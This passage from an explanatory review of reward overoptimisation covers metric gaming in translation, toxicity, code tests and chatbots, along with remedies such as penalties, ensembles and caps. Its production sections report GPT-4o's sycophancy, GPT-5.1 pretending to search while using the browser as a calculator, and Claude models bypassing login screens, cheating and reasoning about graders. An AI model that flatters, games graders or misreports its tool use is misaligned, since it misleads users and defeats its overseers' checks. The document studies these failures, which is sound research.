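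To learn these expectations, the researchers scored translations that Tower-v2 had produced without selection. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict COMET from chrF, COMETKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET (a newer relative of COMET). Selection inflates some of these metrics too, but less than it inflates COMET, and the researchers hoped that combining several would reduce the biases.

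Pombal and colleagues tested MintAdjust on the 2024 competition, using soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric ranked the COMET-selected system against its rivals. MintAdjust scored 0.828, the same as uncorrected COMET to three decimal places. In comparisons with the strongest rivals, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. These differences are very small, although Pombal and colleagues describe their method as more accurate than existing metrics.

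A better version learned from the translations of all the other entries, used only metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and reached 0.866 over all rivals. It was the best of 18 versions tried on the same test data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data. A plain average of the same metrics reached 0.846, which suggests that about half of the gain came from the choice of metrics rather than from the correction.

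Switching metrics did not help, which may be the more useful finding. MetricX scored 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820, slightly worse than COMET, even though COMET had selected the translations. The test covers only one selected system and one selecting metric, so MintAdjust may do better or worse with others.

### Reducing toxicity scores

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) optimised a classifier's score much harder than Google had optimised BLEU. They wanted a 1.4-billion-parameter language model to produce less text that was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. They tried three methods, alone and together.

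The first was to filter the training data with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. The strictest filter dropped every document with a toxicity probability above 5%, which left 22% of the data. With an output filter, the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and a separate classifier picked one with a low toxicity score. Another method, steering, used a small classifier inside the model to shift the model's calculations away from toxic text as it wrote.

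Perspective API also measured the results. The table shows how often it gave at least one of 25 continuations a toxicity probability above 50%. The last column gives the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings of individual continuations.

| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% | 0.49 |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% | 0.30 |
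| Output filter | 5% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and steering | 1% | 8% | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three annotators per continuation. Because high classifier scores had become rare, they included extra high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to correct for this. The annotators confirmed the overall improvement. With few exceptions, versions with lower average classifier scores also had lower average human ratings of toxicity. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter reduced the average human rating from about 0.10 to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

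But people increasingly disagreed with the high scores that remained. After the strongest measures, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a Belgian-style beer, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. For toxic prompts, the correlation between human and classifier ratings within this top band fell from 0.65 to 0.13 with the strictest training filter. It rose back to 0.49 with steering, in the table's last row, but this is weak evidence that steering solves the problem because the annotators had only three continuations in the top band to judge.

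Much of this disagreement would arise even if the model had not learned to exploit the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's texts are toxic, about one flag in six is a false alarm. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 0.2%, about five flags in six are false alarms, although the classifier's error rates have not changed. Further optimisation then mostly removes harmless text.

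Some kinds of harmless text are more at risk than others. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective API flagged. For the model trained with the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 of these and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

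### What the ratings did not reveal

The filters also made the model worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which is higher when the model assigns real text a lower probability. The original model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering the training data raised both, but more for female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for those in the English more typical of white Americans.

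The classifier's bias is a likely cause. It gave 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English a toxicity probability above 50%, compared with 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on it removes more text in that dialect. The bias also affected the evaluation. After filtering, Perspective API still flagged continuations as toxic more often for prompts in African-American English (22% against 14%). Human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects, though they covered only 100 continuations for each.

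People found the filtered models' text about as grammatical, understandable and relevant to the prompt as the original model's. They could not have noticed the loss of coverage because they rated continuations one at a time, and a model that avoids a subject can still write well about everything else.

A small change in loss also doesn't prove that a filter treats all groups alike. Suppose an output filter blocks nearly all text about one group, letting a given document through only once in 100 million attempts. The filter divides the document's probability by at most 100 million, which adds at most 18.4 to its total loss, or less than 0.04 per token if the document has 500 tokens. By comparison, the strictest training filter added 0.17 per token even on the least toxic documents.

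The human ratings also have weaknesses. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.48. The instructions did not specify whether sarcasm, quoted insults or neutral reports of violence count as toxic. Annotators were not asked to consider dialect, and Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have known that members of a group sometimes reclaim offensive terms.

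### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the automated score usually comes from tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared the results of such tests with a reviewer's decision on whether to accept the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a trial with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and considered none of them ready to use.

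All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. These are rough guesses by reviewers who did not maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards, so the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

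METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is larger and uses better-placed judges. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes proposed by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. METR did not tell the reviewers who had written each change. The reviewers also judged 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

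METR used this figure to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR counted that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. After this correction, the models' success rates were still 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The correction assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject good AI code as often as good human code.

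The difference is larger when measured by the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, METR estimated this length at 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. Models released since September 2025 may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review.

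OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. METR found this on only one of the 27 tasks for which maintainers looked at code that the tests had rejected, though it had not chosen those tasks at random.

METR did not optimise anything against the tests in either study. The agents in the 2025 trial never saw the tests, and METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online. The gap therefore shows what tests leave out, but not what happens when a developer optimises for a higher test score. Some of these models' developers may have used other automated tests as a training reward, but METR could not vary that training.

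If training models to pass tests had harmed other qualities of their code, newer models should show a wider gap between success with tests and success with maintainers. The success rate with maintainers did rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the rate with tests, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence weak. The types of fault don't suggest a steady decline in quality either, since the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

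### When people confirmed the gain

Within a single task, optimising harder for a score eventually made the output worse. People rated the summaries of Paulus and colleagues well when training combined ROUGE with next-word prediction, but badly when ROUGE was the only reward. Stiennon's labellers saw summary quality fall as selection by ROUGE continued.

Across tasks, the amount of optimisation explains much less. Google's training moved BLEU by less than one point, and people saw no gain. Welbl and colleagues reduced their classifier's measure of toxicity from 44% to 1%, and people agreed that the text had become less toxic. One reason is that the classifier and the annotators judged the same quality, with nearly the same instructions. The original model also produced many plainly toxic texts that any reasonable classifier could recognise. Raters already considered Google's translations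 close to human ones, so any further improvement would have been in finer differences, which BLEU measures poorly.

The results of a human evaluation also depend on what researchers ask. Paulus and colleagues learned where ROUGE training had failed because they asked about readability and relevance separately. Welbl and colleagues had to measure coverage another way because it can't be judged from a single text. Human raters can also share a bias with the score. Stiennon's labellers preferred the largest model's summaries to those written by the original posters about 70% of the time, but about 65% after adjusting for length.

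Such ratings are easier to interpret when the raters also judge human work. Google's raters gave human translations 4.82 out of 6, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Without those figures, a reader would blame the system for falling short of a perfect score, when much of the shortfall comes from the raters.

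## What happened in deployed systems

Users of a live product ask their own questions and may act on the answers, whereas paid raters judge texts they did not ask for and will never use. There are also enough users to expose recurring behaviours that a few hundred ratings would miss. But evidence from products is harder to interpret. Companies often change several parts of a system at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a problem, and they decide which problems to disclose and in how much detail.

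### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can attach a heart to a reply, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a classifier to predict these reactions and then training the chatbot to earn them.

Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings partly because hearts best predicted whether a new user would stay. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

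The classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, learned from a million replies. Each came with up to ten turns of conversation and a label for whether the user had given it a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share to 10% of the examples. On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one 85% of the time.

Han's team then tested whether the classifier could predict live users' behaviour. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared the classifier's average scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten data points, the true figure could be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be high. Meta removed the numbers from the published graph, so outsiders can't see how much the ten versions differed. None of the versions had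 been trained to earn hearts, so the test measured agreement only on ordinary outputs.

To test the effects of optimisation, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and differed only in the weight on the heart classifier. The optimisation was fairly gentle, because the model repeatedly learned from the best of four replies, with a KL penalty. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. This gave the study a proper control group, which most evidence from live products lacks.

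| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart classifier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Classifier's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Live replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so even this large trial leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain run from 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, but several can come from the same user, so the real intervals are probably wider. The moderate version's gain could therefore be due to chance, though the aggressive version's gain is too large for that.

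The classifier's average score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rates did. Optimisation may therefore have inflated the score a little, but most of the predicted gain was real.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are not very meaningful because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the team used to train the helpfulness reward model, they imply that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56%. These are a reward model's predictions, and the study has no human ratings of helpfulness to check them against.

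### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

Users often give a heart when a conversation has gone well and they are about to leave. In the classifier's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both the goodbye and the heart happen because the user is satisfied and ready to leave. The classifier learned only that the two occur together, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure.

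The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but that seems generous. Its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the researchers' examples, a user returns to an earlier conversation with a greeting, and the moderate version replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

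The goodbyes probably account for few of the extra hearts. "Bye" appeared in about 2% more of the aggressive version's replies than of the baseline's. If each of those replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for about 2 points of the 28% increase. Much of the rest presumably came from a warmer tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

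The team had checked the classifier for the best-known bias of reward models, a preference for long replies, and found no strong one. The length of the chatbot's replies changed by no more than 2%, but checking for length could not reveal a preference for goodbyes.

The classifier predicted users' reactions well, but what users approved of differed from what they needed, which is one of the two gaps described at the start. Hearts are also a weak measure of accuracy. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues recommend using the classifier only alongside other checks. They do not report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates, which would have tested the original reason for choosing hearts.

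### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

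OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account a few days later. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI could check these facts in its own records. In reinforcement learning a model writes new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably trained a program to predict the ratings, as Meta did with hearts.

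Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI inferred the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so OpenAI says they "likely" amplified the shift. The company had earlier given a simpler and more confident explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

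Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new reward or gives figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after. In Meta's trial, a reward for users' approval changed a chatbot's manner even at a modest weight, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. But the changes Meta found were more cheerfulness and more goodbyes, not agreement with bad ideas. The thumbs ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

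The live test's failure to give a warning is easier to explain. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users tend to prefer agreeable replies, a reward based on their ratings will make the model more agreeable, and a test based on their ratings will then count this as an improvement. Real users therefore do not provide an independent check on a system trained to win their approval. Pombal's team found the same problem with learned translation metrics.

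The testers' unease was a better guide in this case, although it was vague and came from a few people. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such judgements even when live tests look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

### A taste for goblins

Other disclosures concern rewards that developers designed themselves. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

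The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins, making mentions nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs containing those words.

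The reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction as with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples strengthened the habit, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI discovered the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

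The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The consequences were mostly comic, but the case is unusually well documented, and it shows that a small bias in a reward can spread to parts of a product where the reward was never used. A slight tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than an odd word, which is easy to count.

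### Exploited graders in production training

GPT-5.1 also learned a deceptive behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. According to a passage attributed to OpenAI and quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the behaviour made up most of GPT-5.1's deception in live use. A forum post is a weak source for the cause, but the behaviour is well documented. OpenAI's graders still found it in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, a later model.

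Goodbyes and goblins are surface features of a text. Wang and colleagues describe a range that runs from such features to a model exploiting the tools, tests or files that developers use to observe its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports exploitation of this kind in training tasks that involved operating a computer.

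A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login screen but did not supply credentials. The automated reward favoured attempts in which the model guessed credentials or found another way past the screen. Anthropic then tested its models on tasks without this training flaw. When they met a login screen without credentials, all the Claude models it tested tried to get past it every time. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 went further and interfered more seriously with the computer's software. In a separate test of other kinds of cheating on unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time.

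Anthropic concludes that the behaviour spread from the flawed tasks to others. This is plausible, but every model it tested behaved this way, so it had no unaffected model to compare them with.

Anthropic then audited all its computer-use training tasks. About half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat, and the company temporarily removed these from future training. It had tested new tasks for such flaws before using them, but the older models it used for testing were not capable enough to find some of the exploits. It had also not rechecked older tasks after improving its tests. A more capable model may therefore exploit a grader that earlier models could not.

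Cheating on programming tasks was rarely rewarded. Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, search for training attempts in which a model looked outside the task for answers or hidden tests and was rewarded for it. On one large group of tasks, this happened in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. The models tried to cheat far more often than they were rewarded for it. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of these models, Opus 4.8 flagged 20% to 28% of each model's attempts as trying to cheat, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

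These rates depend on another automated rater, which could miss a well-hidden exploit or mistake ordinary resourcefulness for cheating. Even low rates can matter in a long training run. In a run of a million attempts, a rate of 0.06% would mean 600 rewards for cheating, and each would make the behaviour slightly more likely.

Mythos 5.1 also often reasoned about how a grader would judge its work, even when the task did not mention one. At the start of reinforcement learning, it did so in most of the longer programming attempts. At the end of training, it did so in around 5% of attempts at tasks meant to teach honesty and other good conduct. Anthropic thinks most of this reasoning did not lead to cheating, and the rate hardly grew during training. The reasoning still shows that the model's work is partly directed at the grader, which a developer could not learn from the scores alone.

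Anthropic found the login problem through better monitoring and by having people read training records. The reward did not reveal the problem, because successful cheating scored the same as real success. Developers now treat grading as a safety issue. For example, OpenAI lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026.

### Automated graders that forecast live behaviour

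Automated graders have worked better for measuring deployed models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used a GPT-5 grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as prohibited sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After the release, they used the same grader to check real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

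Real conversations have an advantage over specially written tests because models can usually recognise the tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it classified as tests about 99% or more of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5% of the simulated conversations and 5% of the real ones.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate on average as the forecasts.

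The method was more useful when rates changed between models. Eleven of GPT-5.4's rates differed from the previous model's by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of them the simulation's prediction was more accurate than assuming no change. The team also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in 7.

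The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated setting and the live product, and probably not from the grader. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers also found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

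The same grader supplied the forecasts and the measured rates, so any consistent mistake would affect both. The results show that simulation can predict the grader's later verdicts, but whether those verdicts agree with people's has to be checked separately, as OpenAI had done for earlier system cards. The study also used the grader only to measure GPT-5.4's replies. This is less demanding than serving as a training reward, because the model was not being trained to score well with the grader.

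Outside researchers cannot fully repeat this work because only the developer has recent conversations from its own product. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat collection instead, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

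## Tests of ways to limit the damage

OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins, and Anthropic withdrew its flawed training tasks, but only after models had learned the behaviour. To prevent such damage, developers can limit how far training moves a policy, combine several raters, cap each score, retrain the rater, or replace it with an exact check. These remedies change what optimisation produces, whereas a correction such as MintAdjust changes only the reported score. Most tests of the remedies treat a gold model or an automated benchmark as the truth, so it is less certain that people would see the same benefit.

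### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls, but the figures available during training don't show when to stop. The proxy score keeps rising, and KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that all the methods it compares need some access to the true score.

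A developer can check whether outputs have got worse during training by asking people to compare the latest ones with those from an earlier point. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so a fall to 45% would be noticeable. Each check would cost $120 at the price Dubois and colleagues paid. Prediction-powered inference can slightly reduce the number of human labels needed, provided those labels cover outputs from the version being checked.

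Choosing the weight of a KL penalty requires the same information. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty works much like stopping early. If the weight is too low, quality still falls, and if it is too high, the policy misses improvements.

### A stronger penalty on unlikely outputs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty based on chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead of KL divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its starting probability. χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalises outputs that were rare under the starting policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy always writes something that the starting policy wrote 2% of the time, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is 49.

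Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy score and true quality have a correlation of r under the starting policy, then

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. To get the largest guaranteed gain, a developer should maximise

average proxy score − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score. The better the proxy, the weaker the penalty needs to be.

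In the three-output example, the rare output C has the highest score and the lowest quality. The correlation is 0.88 and σ is 0.07, so the penalty has a weight of 0.034. The best policy under this penalty produces A 95% of the time, C 5% of the time, and never B. Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.87, compared with 0.86 under the best KL penalty. The formula guarantees at least 0.83.

The weakness is that the developer has to know r. A sample of 50 labelled outputs has a 36% chance of not including C. In that case, it contains only A and B, which the rater scores in the right order, so the estimated correlation is 1, the penalty disappears, and the policy ends up always writing C.

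Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change for systems that take many steps. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore penalise differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions, and train a second network to estimate these differences.

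The table gives the median true reward over five runs for each kind of χ² penalty. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
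| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same | – |

Penalising a system for departing from its starting policy in the situations it reached, as well as in its actions, achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic policy. The proxy for pandemic policy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause, and staying close to the starting policy cannot supply that information.

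For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same. A KL penalty reached 16.81 on this task, so the advantage of χ² was small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers picked the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a developer could not do without human labels.

### Several raters at once

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs that they score differently. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

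These rules work well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose every model gives a good answer a score of 1. A bad answer should score 0, but each model has a 10% chance of giving it a 3. The table shows how often the bad answer beats the good one. In the bottom row, half of each model's mistakes come from a flaw that all five share.

| Mistakes | One model | Mean of five | Mean minus half the variance | Lowest of five |
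|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Half shared | 10% | 7% | 5% | 5% |

Averaging the scores gives little protection because two mistaken models are enough to raise a bad answer's score to 1.2. Taking the lowest score is safer because all five models have to be wrong. But no rule for combining scores can catch the 5% of bad answers that exploit the shared flaw, and optimisation searches for these. Among 100 bad answers tried, the chance that at least one gets past the lowest-score rule is 0.1% when the models' mistakes are independent and 99% when half are shared.

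Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 75% compared with a single model. The gold score never fell with the lowest-score or variance rule, but it did with the mean. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement.

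Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each. On ordinary summaries, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

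Reward models with the same pretraining shared more errors than those pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation when a separate language model scored the outputs than when this reward model did.

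Even separate pretraining left errors that all five models shared. In the training data for a chatbot, about 8% of the answers were lists, both among those people preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the models in an ensemble tend to score borderline cases differently, but can all make the same mistake about text far from their training data.

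Ensembles also need more computation, because every output needs several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as several small scoring layers on one shared model, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. It also cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles, whose members each have their own small set of added parameters, resisted exploitation better than shared models with separate scoring layers. This fits Eisenstein's finding, since models that share more of their parameters probably share more errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even LoRA ensembles need extra memory and computation.

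### Caps instead of weighted sums

When a reward has several parts, a policy can raise the total by improving the easiest part. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the part for correct answers fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Exact rules checked all three parts, so the problem came from how the researchers had combined them.

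Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a cap on each score. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores, one from METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also recognises synonyms, and one from a classifier that checked whether a reply had the same purpose as the reference reply. They treated an average of other automated metrics as the truth. As training raised either score, this average rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a proxy point. In the earlier recommendation example, the proxy points for revenue and engagement would both be 5.

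Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting policy while holding each score at its proxy point. It looks for a balance point of

−KL divergence + Σ ξᵢ × (scoreᵢ − capᵢ),

where the policy tries to raise the total and the training procedure adjusts each weight ξᵢ to lower it. When a score is below its cap, its weight rises. When the score is above the cap, the weight falls and can become negative, so the policy loses reward by raising that score any further.

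This method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights, and its results held up better when training ran three times as long. The comparison was fair in that each method had ten preparatory runs to find its caps or its best fixed weights. The caps need to be fairly accurate, because raising or lowering them by 10% made the final result worse. Caps found for each score separately did worse than caps found for both together, because raising one score changes the point at which the other stops being useful.

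Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the caps during a single, longer run by checking the true score at intervals. This saved computation but still required access to the true score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same idea to a learned reward model. It finds the cap by training several policies without a KL penalty and plotting their results against a gold model, then uses the most cautious cap.

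Other researchers have worked on making constraints more reliable. The guarantee for Moskovitz's method covers only the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops theory for the final policy, though with minimum scores instead of caps. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) aims to ensure that raising a constraint's weight makes the policy comply with it more.

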